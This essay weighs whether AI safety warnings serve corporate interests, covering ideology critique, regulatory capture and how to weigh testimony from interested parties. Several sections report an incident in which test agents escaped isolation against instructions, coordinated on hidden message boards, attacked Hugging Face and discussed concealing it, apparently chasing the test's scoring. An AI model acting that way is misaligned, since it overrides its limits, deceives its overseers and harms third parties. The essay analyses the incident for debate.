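# Do AI safety concerns serve capital? The critique, the evidence, and the part of organised labour in AI governance

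## What the dispute is about

For more than a decade, some of the people who build artificial intelligence have warned that it could do catastrophic harm, or even cause human extinction. Critics on the left and the right reply that these warnings serve the companies that issue them. They say the warnings make the product sound powerful, draw attention from the damage AI already does, or lead to rules that only a large company can afford to follow. The research and advocacy behind the warnings is usually called AI safety. It aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially loss of human control and catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to design a disease. Existential risk, the worst case, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future.

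The dispute moved to the centre of American politics in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned over the dangers of AI. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked the industry to slow down and governments to help it do so. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models, by agreement or by law. Amodei said he did not mean a halt. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", according to Townhall's *AI Leaders Call for Regulation of the Industry* (2026).

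The attack from the right came within a day. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if their models frightened them, but to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. The word "cartel" has some legal force here, because rivals who agree on how fast each will improve its products risk breaking American competition law. Amodei had conceded that some kinds of coordination would need government support. From the left, the British socialist writer Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are really saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment.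 He called the whole scenario a fantasy, whereas Sacks was willing to suppose that the unreleased models might be dangerous.

The events behind the dispute began in 2015, when Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and Amodei asked a Senate committee for regulation. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year over safety. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*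 (2026). In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The same month, 1,171 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, Coxon resigned, and Amodei published his essay. Four subscribers also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company for collusion that month, and on the 29th the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). On 30 November Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*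 (2026), and OpenAI's leaders published a memo of their own. Congress had still passed no new law, as *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column carried by Ya Libnan, noted.

### The parties

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Laws identify these companies by the computing power they use, their revenue, or both, and the size above which a law's duties apply is called its threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access to models that stay on servers the companies control.

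Other companies, such as Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A business that runs one needs no subscription from OpenAI. Safety advocates worry about these models because users can also remove the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by a little over four months. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites that figure in asking why the warnings have grown louder now. Investors in start-ups tend to side with the open-weight developers. The best known is Marc Andreessen, who has said that Biden administration officials told him AI would be a game for two or three big companies and that he should not fund new ones. PJ Media's *The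 AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats the story, which rests on Andreessen's account and is, as he admits, partly paraphrase.

Capital interests are the interests of those who own or finance AI companies, as opposed to those who work for a wage. The owners do not all want the same thing, so anyone who says that safety concerns serve capital has to say which owners benefit. A rule that made open-weight models more expensive to release might help Anthropic's shareholders and hurt Andreessen's fund. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry, told Trump that there had been too much alarmism about AI.

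Safety organisations are mostly nonprofits that study or publicise the dangers. METR tests models for risky abilities, and Amodei named it as the sort of body that should have permanent access inside the companies. People and money pass between these organisations and the companies, and critics often treat them as one bloc, but many safety advocates think the companies are reckless. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, called the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to its rivals "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Kokotajlo, who now runs a safety group, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times).

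Critics of present-day harms focus on surveillance, the taking of creative work without consent, the pay and conditions of data workers in poor countries, and the use of AI in war. They include the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* (2025) treats existential risk as a scam that exaggerates the power of a machine for predicting words. Such critics often use Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims about a technology's power. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, does not go so far. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but still found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the companies plausible and disturbing, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

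Free-market critics such as Sacks object to the cost of rules and the power they would give officials. Anti-monopoly writers also suspect a cartel but want more public control of the industry. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks.

Socialists disagree about the extinction warnings. Sanders takes them seriously enough to want a ban, while Seymour dismissed them on X as a "PR game". Leigh Phillips (2026) quoted that post and argued against it in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, published in Jacobin, which also ran Seymour's essay. Phillips pointed out that "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" ends with a real wolf, and that suspecting a motive is no substitute for examining the evidence. Union members' interests also differ. The building trades (construction unions)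 gain jobs when companies build data centres, while a call-centre union may lose jobs to the software that runs in them.

### Four claims

Four different claims travel together in this argument, often within a paragraph.

1. The marketing claim: the warnings are insincere, and executives issue them to sell products or shares.
2. The rationalisation claim: the people who warn believe what they say, but they believe it because it suits them. A rationalisation is a justification, often sincere, that someone holds because it serves their interests and not because of the evidence.
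3. The distraction claim: the warnings draw attention from harms that AI is already doing.
4. The entrenchment claim: the rules that the warnings lead to protect large firms from competition.

Seymour's Jacobin essay shows how easily a writer can slide between the marketing, rationalisation and distraction claims. Its title makes the marketing claim, but in the text Seymour accepts that Coxon and the Anthropic researcher who backed him up speak in good faith, which leaves only the other two claims.

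Critics on the right usually call the entrenchment claim regulatory capture, though the term is broader. Regulatory capture means shaping rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A captured regulator may keep rivals out. Erick Erickson's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (Townhall, 2026) gives the example of America's former Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in forty years. But a captured regulator may also write rules too weak to bind anyone, and a company that successfully lobbies to weaken a safety bill has also shaped the rules in its favour.

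An analogy from the writer Cal Newport helps separate the claims. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less careful car makers exist. He means this to sound absurd. Suppose the truck maker also asks for a compulsory fire test.

Each of the four claims can be true without the other three. If the executives do not believe their own warning but issue it because buyers associate a dangerous engine with a powerful one, while newspapers go on covering the brakes that already fail and the government never adopts the test, only the marketing claim is true. If the executives do believe in the fires, because the belief lets them see themselves as the careful makers whom the world needs while they go on selling trucks, only the rationalisation claim is true. If the engineers have good evidence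 of a fire risk, no test follows, and the newspapers drop the brake story, only the distraction claim is true. In the last case, the evidence is good, the brakes stay in the news, and the government adopts a test that costs each company $10 million. Only the entrenchment claim is true here, because a maker of a million trucks pays $10 a truck, while a maker of a thousand pays $10,000 a truck and closes.

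In each of these versions, someone still has to inspect the fuel line to find out whether the trucks burn. Executives can lie about a danger that turns out to be real, and engineers can be wrong despite good evidence.

(One person cannot both disbelieve a warning and sincerely hold it, so the marketing and rationalisation claims exclude each other for any single speaker. They can both be true of an industry with many thousands of employees.)

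### What would test each claim

The best evidence for the marketing claim would be private messages in which executives mock the danger they describe in public. Without such messages, warnings look like advertising if they begin when a company needs money and stop when they cost it money, but not if they come from people with nothing to sell. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of a debate in October 2013 in which Amodei argued with safety advocates about the dangers of superintelligence, when he did not work in the technology industry. This makes it hard to argue that he invented the worry for Anthropic's benefit. The record is weaker evidence about other executives, and it does not rule out that Amodei now repeats the worry for profit.

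Sacks proposed judging the companies by their conduct. If they were sincere, they would slow down unasked, and if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But an honest company could fail this test and a cynical one could pass it. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so a frightened company might well keep going. And Sacks wrote that slowing down would be good business, since a serious cyberattack by a company's models would expose it to huge liability. Both companies did later slow down to some degree. OpenAI paused training of most of its capable models in September, at what it called a competitive cost, and Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Sacks still described Amodei's plan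 for legislation as regulatory capture, but by then he was objecting to the effect of the rules, which is a separate claim from insincerity.

The share sale also does little to settle the dispute. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors, and Anthropic raised its $81.3 billion ten weeks after Amodei's essay. The warnings plainly did not deter investors, but nobody has observed what the same investors would have paid without them, so it is unknown whether the warnings attracted any.

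Rationalisation is harder to test, because the people concerned sincerely believe what they say. It helps to compare people who have a stake with people who do not, or the same people before and after they acquire one. If belief in the danger rose with shareholdings, that would support the claim, but if independent academics worried just as much, interest could not be the whole explanation. The content of the belief matters too, since a rationalisation should favour convenient conclusions. Seymour thinks he sees this in the argument that conscientious people must build dangerous AI before worse people do. Mowshowitz, who fears AI far more than Seymour does, similarly complains that Amodei has to believe careful engineering can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

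People who offer reassurance about AI face the same suspicion. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, says he is not worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Motives can also be mixed, so proof of a commercial motive would not rule out a concern about safety. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies calling for pacing have some safety concerns and some commercial anxiety.

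The distraction claim is about effects, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone is sincere. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was once again pushing aside present dangers, such as military systems that already help to kill people. Her claim would be stronger if news coverage, legislators' time or research money for present harms fell when extinction was in the headlines, by more than other events could explain, and weaker if concern about both kinds of harm rose together or the same laws dealt with both. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, written in 2024 from within the safety camp, notes that both camps backed the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. It also quotes Nick Clegg, then at Meta, asking people to focus on current problems instead of "speculative future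 risks". A company that opposes rules on future models can likewise use present harms as a distraction.

Whether a safety law entrenches large firms also depends on its effects, not its supporters' sincerity, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* grants that Amodei may mean well. The signs of entrenchment would be fewer small firms entering the market after the law takes effect, more of them selling out to larger ones, and compliance costs that stay the same however small the firm. Sacks says that audits are a fixed cost which a big company with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses are building. The strength of his claim depends on the text of the bill: it loses much of its force if duties begin only at a high threshold, because most of those small developers would then have no duties, but it is strong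 if duties follow every modified copy of an open-weight model. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the law from that of the price of computing power, which keeps most newcomers away from the frontier whether or not Congress acts.

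## Arguments that safety concern is a rationalisation, and the replies

Richard Seymour grants in Jacobin that Jacob Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger both mean what they say. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Seymour's charge is ideology, which in the critical sense means a set of beliefs that helps keep one group in power and persists for that reason. Sincerity is no defence against this charge, because people can sincerely believe things that suit their employers. But ideology is harder to prove than a lie, and philosophers have worked out in some detail what a proof would need.

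### What a charge of ideology asserts

Raymond Geuss, in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), distinguished three faults people may mean when they call a belief ideological. The fault may lie in the belief's content, if it is false or goes beyond the evidence; in its function, if it helps sustain an unjust arrangement; or in its origin, if people hold it from motives they could not admit to themselves and still believe it.

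Critics of AI safety say that language models cannot do what the warnings describe, that the warnings help AI companies, and that the people who issue them would believe something else if they worked somewhere else. Each charge needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others.

Suppose the warnings do help the companies. That alone would not explain why anyone believes them. Umbrella makers profit from forecasts of rain, and nobody thinks the profits explain the forecasts. The social theorist Jon Elster pressed this objection against Marxists for years. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) he listed what someone has to show in order to explain a practice by its benefit to a group:

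1. The practice has a certain effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who carry on the practice do not intend the effect.
4. The group does not recognise that the practice causes it.
5. The effect keeps the practice going, by a causal loop that passes through the group.

Elster's complaint was that writers usually showed the benefit and assumed the loop. (If people do intend the effect, the explanation is an ordinary one about motives. In the case of AI it would be the marketing claim.)

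G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher who had defended such explanations in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), thought Elster asked too much. Suppose factories in an industry grow whenever larger ones would be cheaper to run, and stay small whenever they would not. An observer can reasonably conclude that the savings explain the growth without knowing whether managers planned it or the small factories went bankrupt. Naturalists before Darwin were right that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, though they could not say how this benefit had led to the bones being hollow.

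Cohen's standard is easier to meet than Elster's, but it still requires a pattern, and one executive who gave warnings and grew rich is not enough to show one. Alarm about AI would have to spread where it helps the owners of AI companies and fade where it hurts them.

A critic who only wants to show harm doesn't need to explain why people hold their beliefs about AI. An essay published by the LPE Project argues that companies use the threat of replacement by AI to make workers accept lower pay and harder work, and that the threat works whether or not the employer believes it. This argument is only about the threat's effects, so what happens to pay and conditions will confirm or refute it.

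For the fear of catastrophe, there are four plausible mechanisms that could supply Elster's loop.

A company that calls AI dangerous and builds it anyway will attract people who believe that the danger is real and that the work is justified. People who think the danger rules out building AI stay away or leave. After a few years, almost all the staff hold both beliefs, even though nobody has changed their mind.

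**Funding.** Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) treats hype as a structural part of an industry funded by venture capital. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and hope that one will become enormous, which puts founders who describe their products modestly and accurately at a disadvantage. Even a warning that AI might end the world suggests a large opportunity to these investors. Donors can have a similar effect on nonprofits if they fund only research into dangers they already fear.

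**Status.** If AI is as dangerous as the warnings say, the people who build it are among the most important people alive. Philip Ball argues in Prospect that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of very clever men making things others cannot comprehend, and now seems to believe it.

**Motivated reasoning.** People look harder for reasons to keep a well-paid job than for reasons to leave it.

Not all of these mechanisms would make people fear AI. Motivated reasoning normally leads people to think their own work is harmless. A cigarette company's staff, for example, have a financial reason to doubt that cigarettes kill. A salary at an AI company most obviously encourages the belief that it is right to keep building AI. The belief that AI is dangerous needs some other explanation, such as status, selection, or the evidence.

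### Where the fear comes from

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made an early and much-discussed attempt to explain the fear itself. His *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with an example from Elon Musk, which New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reprints. In the example, an AI assigned to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it ruins civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang replied that companies already behave like this when they pursue growth whatever the consequences.

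He then asked why anyone should expect a superintelligent machine to behave like that. Superintelligence is such a vague idea, he said, that one could as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician busy with theorems too abstract for humans. Yet Silicon Valley always comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism" (quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend*, a 2017 MetaFilter discussion). Chiang concluded that technology billionaires had unconsciously made "a devil in their own image". Psychologists call this projection, which means seeing in others a trait one does not want to see in oneself.

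The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He wrote that amateur therapists tell a woman who thinks her husband hates their children that she is projecting her own hatred, and are then shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the children. He also disputed the history, writing that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out the original theory, and that Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology tycoons did. If the fear did not start in Silicon Valley, the psychology of Silicon Valley cannot explain its origin, though it might explain why the fear caught on so well there.

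Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. They thought Chiang was using the fear of AI to say something about capitalism, and left open whether AI was dangerous. That is a fair reading of much of the essay, but if it is right, the essay is not evidence against the danger. The remark about genies and mathematicians, however, is a claim that the fear lacks a reason, and safety researchers do offer one. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and hard to reach after someone has switched you off, so a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would still have a use for more computers. This argument may be wrong, but it does not depend on whether the person making it is a capitalist.

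In a later New Yorker essay, Chiang directly examined the idea that a program could design ever better versions of itself and found its assumptions implausible, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. That argument is about computers, and its strength doesn't depend on whether any billionaire has worried about AI.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, looked for the origin of safety concern in intellectual history instead of psychology. Their article *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) names seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the older ones hope to transcend human biology and spread through space, and the later ones concern how to reason well, give well, and weigh the interests of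 people in the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the bundle inspires both the people racing to build artificial general intelligence (a system that can do nearly any intellectual task) and the people who warn about it, and that both groups use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability for harm.

The shared background is real, but it cannot explain why someone fears AI, because people who share it disagree sharply about the danger. The investor Marc Andreessen wants AI developed as fast as possible, and his 2023 manifesto, quoted in Hart-Landsberg's *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, lists "existential risk" among the ideas that demoralise society. Peter Thiel, another investor, has at times called effective altruists the Antichrist. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) miss this division when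 they say that ties between Thiel, Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance moved existential risk to the centre of American policy.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on history. Engineers test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but nobody can draw up such a test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, and many people who fear extinction from AI would agree.

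To reject a belief because of where it came from is to commit the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, and benzene does have a ring structure. Roger White's *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) concludes, broadly, that a belief's origin on its own undermines it much less than people suppose. The origin matters when it gives us information about the evidence.

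If I learn that the needle on a thermometer reading 20 degrees was painted on, I lose my reason for thinking that it is 20 degrees, but I have not learned that it isn't. Similarly, if an engineer would fear AI however the models behaved, his fear is not evidence about the models. Amodei was arguing about superintelligence in 2013, long before Anthropic existed. That suggests his worry did not begin as a defence of the company's interests, but he also had it before there was any modern language model to observe. Evidence that outsiders can check would help, because then nobody has to rely on an engineer's word.

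### Can a word predictor have goals?

Most of the critics on the left also claim that the machines are not the kind of thing that could be dangerous in this way. According to Phillips, Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* describes AI as an elaborate autocomplete that regularly makes things up. Bender and her co-authors had earlier called such a program a "stochastic parrot" because it pieces together likely sequences of words without understanding them. Hart-Landsberg thinks the most powerful current systems look like technological dead ends. He quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who compares hoping that a better word predictor will become a conscious superbeing to hoping that breeding faster horses will produce a locomotive.

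Seymour's version is the most careful about goals. He writes that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He describes it as a fixed function that runs when somebody uses it, has no inner life and does not persist between uses. He accepts that researchers may speak of its "goals" as a convenient way to predict its output, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat those goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on.

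The thermostat is a useful comparison, but it does not quite support his argument. If you open a window in winter, a thermostat makes the boiler work harder, counteracting what you did even though it has no desires. Whether 20 degrees counts as its goal is a question about words. The warnings depend on the practical question of whether a system that meets an obstacle will find another way to the same result, including ways its makers have forbidden.

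In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some 1,200 agents (language models with tools that let them act on computers). Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, reports that investigators found the agents had built themselves secret message boards, where they planned the attack on Hugging Face and discussed how to cover it up, leaving tens of thousands of messages. Phillips adds that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and had explicit instructions not to go online. METR, the testing organisation, judged in its August 2026 report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

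Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) reports Seymour's answer that OpenAI had given the models tools and loosened their safety restrictions to see what they could do, so the programs did what OpenAI had set them up to do, and no machine rebelled. The point about loosened restrictions is a good one, because it means the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary commercial model would attack someone. But it does not explain why the agents left the test when their instructions said not to. A program doing what its makers set it up to do is also close to what safety researchers have feared all along. In their scenario, developers reward a system for a high score, and it pursues the score by means they never wanted, without any rebellion.

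The incident also counters two of Seymour's more technical points. A model's parameters do stay fixed while it runs, but an agent can write messages and read them later, so a plan can outlast any single use of the model. The agents also formed intermediate goals, such as getting online, recruiting other agents and hiding the traces, which takes only ordinary planning.

This is far short of extinction. Futrelle notes that the agents did not show superhuman intelligence and only acted as though they felt excitement. None of these accounts describes an agent keeping a hidden aim across tasks for months, as the worst scenarios require. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, but that is her impression and not a measurement. The left-wing magazine publisher Nathan Robinson, whom Phillips quotes, asked by what mechanism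 AI would kill literally everyone, and the July attack does not reveal one.

Seymour also doubts the machines' intellectual ability. He points out that when OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, it had worked from two mathematicians' results, and the claim had not been through scientific review. Those are good reasons not to accept that result yet. But in October OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) with 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and the company says the rest may contain errors. "Autocomplete" describes the first stage of training, in which developers have a model predict text. They then reward it for completing tasks, and neither stage sets an obvious limit on what the model can do.

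The academic literature on existential risk has faults. Bareis and colleagues searched two journal databases in September 2024 and read 81 papers closely. They found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and very little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Several papers define a dangerous AI as a conscious one, and one predicts that machines will develop motives once they become aware of their own mortality. Anyone who thinks the case for existential risk rests on arguments like these has good reason to dismiss it.

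But the case that worries people at the companies does not require a conscious machine. Bareis and colleagues left out blogs and books, although they say these dominate the debate, and they ran their search almost two years before the Hugging Face attack. Their criticism applies to much of the scholarship, but it does not address the evidence from the agents.

### Criti-hype, and risk as a reason to build

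Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) mainly to criticise academics and journalists, not AI engineers. He thought these critics took technology companies' boasts at face value and then called the result frightening instead of wonderful. If a company says its app can steer people's behaviour and a professor warns that it can, the professor has repeated the advertisement. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel criticised researchers for studying fashionable new technologies instead of those already hurting people.

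The term "criti-hype" now covers warnings from company staff too. Vice, introducing a podcast interview with Vinsel, described warnings of ruin as what people tell you when they are selling something. This extension matters because Vinsel's professor knew only what the company had announced, whereas an engineer may have seen the model's behaviour first-hand. The label also cannot show that a warning is exaggerated, because applying it correctly requires evidence that the machine is less powerful than the warning suggests.

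Seymour goes further than the label. He sets out how a sincere fear could serve a company:

1. Researchers believe that AI could kill everyone.
2. They believe that somebody will build it whatever they do.
3. They conclude that careful people, such as themselves, had better build it first.
4. So the greater the danger, the stronger the case for giving them money and letting them hurry.

"The risk is the justification," he writes. He finds the same reasoning in OpenAI's founding, when fear of what AI might do was part of the case for competing with Google's DeepMind.

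This argument is much better than the claim that extinction makes good advertising. It includes a mechanism, as Elster demanded: the conclusion brings in money, the money pays for more people who accept the conclusion, and both depend on the fear. It also explains why people would build a machine that they think may kill them, which otherwise looks bizarre.

However, the third step is the convenient one, and the first may be true even if the third is a rationalisation. If AI could kill everyone and careful engineers cannot prevent it, nobody should build it, which is roughly what Bernie Sanders proposes to write into law. Someone who accepts Seymour's whole account of how the fear works inside a company may end up more frightened, because that account implies that the people in charge have a strong motive to overrate their own carefulness.

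*AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) argues that capitalist interests have captured AI governance as a whole, through lobbying and through the choice to develop the kinds of model that are useful to capital. It calls for an explicitly anti-capitalist policy with democratic control of the infrastructure. Its main examples are the EU's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which it says put growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare. If this is right, capital's influence has produced rules that favour business rather than excessive caution, which gives little support to the idea that fear of catastrophe serves capital.

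Some writers on the left think that attacking hype misses the main problem. Blix, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, observes that calling a product hype is a technical claim that it does less than its makers say. If all the hype vanished tomorrow, he writes, hardly any problem would go away, because the political projects behind AI would continue. The security expert Bruce Schneier also separates technical questions from political ones. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), he recommends taxing profits, enforcing antitrust law and making companies pay the environmental costs of AI. All of these could be good policies whether or not the machines are dangerous.

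### Denying the danger pays too

If profit makes a belief suspect, the belief that AI is safe is suspect too. In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the argument from profit in The Obsolete Newsletter by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms that had profited from the AI boom. If fear of extinction served such firms, one would expect their leaders to have been spreading it.

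Lovely found only one current leader of a large technology company, Musk, who had said outright that AI posed an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who perhaps gained more from the boom than anyone, compared AI to a microwave oven and said that he had never worried about it. The link between denial and commercial interest is unusually plain in a story Lovely retells from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to get him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

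Sam Altman's record is harder to interpret. In February 2015 he said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 mentioned no danger except disruption to jobs. Lovely takes this as evidence that investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation push executives to sound more reassuring as their companies grow.

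One of Lovely's readers drew the opposite lesson, that Altman talked up the danger while it brought in support for OpenAI and stopped once there was more money in reassurance. Lovely largely agreed that this could have happened at least once, though he guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. The reader's version fits Cohen's pattern rather well, since Altman stops raising the alarm just as doing so becomes expensive. Then in September 2026 Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down. He may have changed his position for convenience again, or the change may be related to a break-in at another company by OpenAI's agents two months earlier.

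Lovely's survey shows that big technology companies as a group do not promote fear of extinction. It does not show that the fear is justified, or whether the few companies that do promote it gain by doing so. It also makes motive a poor basis for choosing sides, since a reader who discounts Amodei because he runs Anthropic must also discount Huang because he runs Nvidia.

### Profit as a cause of the danger

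One socialist position holds that people are right both to distrust the companies and to fear the machines. Lovely set it out in a long article for Jacobin's winter issue on AI, and summarises the article in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. Most of the money in AI goes into making systems more capable, more autonomous and more profitable. An obedient machine that could do any job would be an employer's ideal worker, because it would draw no wages and join no union. So companies have a reason to build it before their rivals do, even at considerable risk.

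Lovely then considers what happens if they succeed. Machines that can do research could be copied in huge numbers and put to work improving AI, which might make progress much faster. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so Lovely thinks unplugging it if it misbehaved might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

Lovely uses Chiang's comparison to argue for safety concern. His left-wing friends tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, but he does not find this reassuring. If companies pursue one number at the expense of everything else, they are bad institutions to put in charge of building a machine that might do the same.

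The argument assumes that such machines are possible, so it fails if Bender and Hanna are right about the technology. It also applies outside capitalism, since two governments racing for military advantage would have a similar reason to cut corners. But it does show that opposing the owners of AI companies is no reason to call the danger unreal. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) concludes that managing AI's risks will mean taking on the concentrated power of the industry.

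Phillips reaches a similar view but pays more attention to who is raising the concerns. He admits that history gives sceptics some support. People predicted disasters from overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and black holes that the Large Hadron Collider might make, and those disasters did not happen. The hype over cryptocurrency and Zuckerberg's Metaverse also came from many of the same places as the talk of AI risk. But many of those now asking for precautions do not work for AI companies. Phillips names Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system, and the British government's AI Security Institute, which has turned to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks.

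Bailey does not own an AI company, so it is hard to see his warning as a sales pitch, but he was talking about banks, not extinction. Phillips says that one can find extinction implausible and still conclude that advanced AI is far more dangerous than the sceptics allow.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* says that left-wing movements have mostly stayed out of this argument. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who says the left has "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. Achiam's job gives him an interest in what the left says about AI, but readers can check his claim fairly easily against what left-wing magazines print.

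### Discounting an interested witness

An example with invented numbers can help show how much a warning should count when it comes from someone who may profit by it. Suppose that before hearing any testimony, you think there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger. Then out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit what you know so far, the danger is real in 100 and absent in the other 900.

Now the chief executive of an AI company warns you about it. He has commercial reasons to do so, and you think he would give the warning in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 60% of the safe ones. He would therefore give it in 80 dangerous worlds and 540 safe ones. Since 80 out of 620 is about 13%, your estimate should rise from 10% to about 13%.

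Suppose instead that an employee you had picked out beforehand resigns over the danger and gives up a lot of money. You think she would do this in 10% of the dangerous worlds and 2% of the safe ones. If you start again from 10%, with 100 dangerous worlds and 900 safe ones, she resigns in 10 dangerous worlds and 18 safe ones, so your estimate should rise to 10 out of 28, or about 36%. It rises because her resignation, though unlikely in either case, is five times as likely if the danger is real.

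| Illustrative evidence | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | 10% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A chief executive warns | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| A chief executive reassures | 70% | 90% | 8% |
| One particular employee resigns at great cost | 10% | 2% | 36% |
| At least one of 2,000 employees resigns | almost 100% | 86% | 11% |

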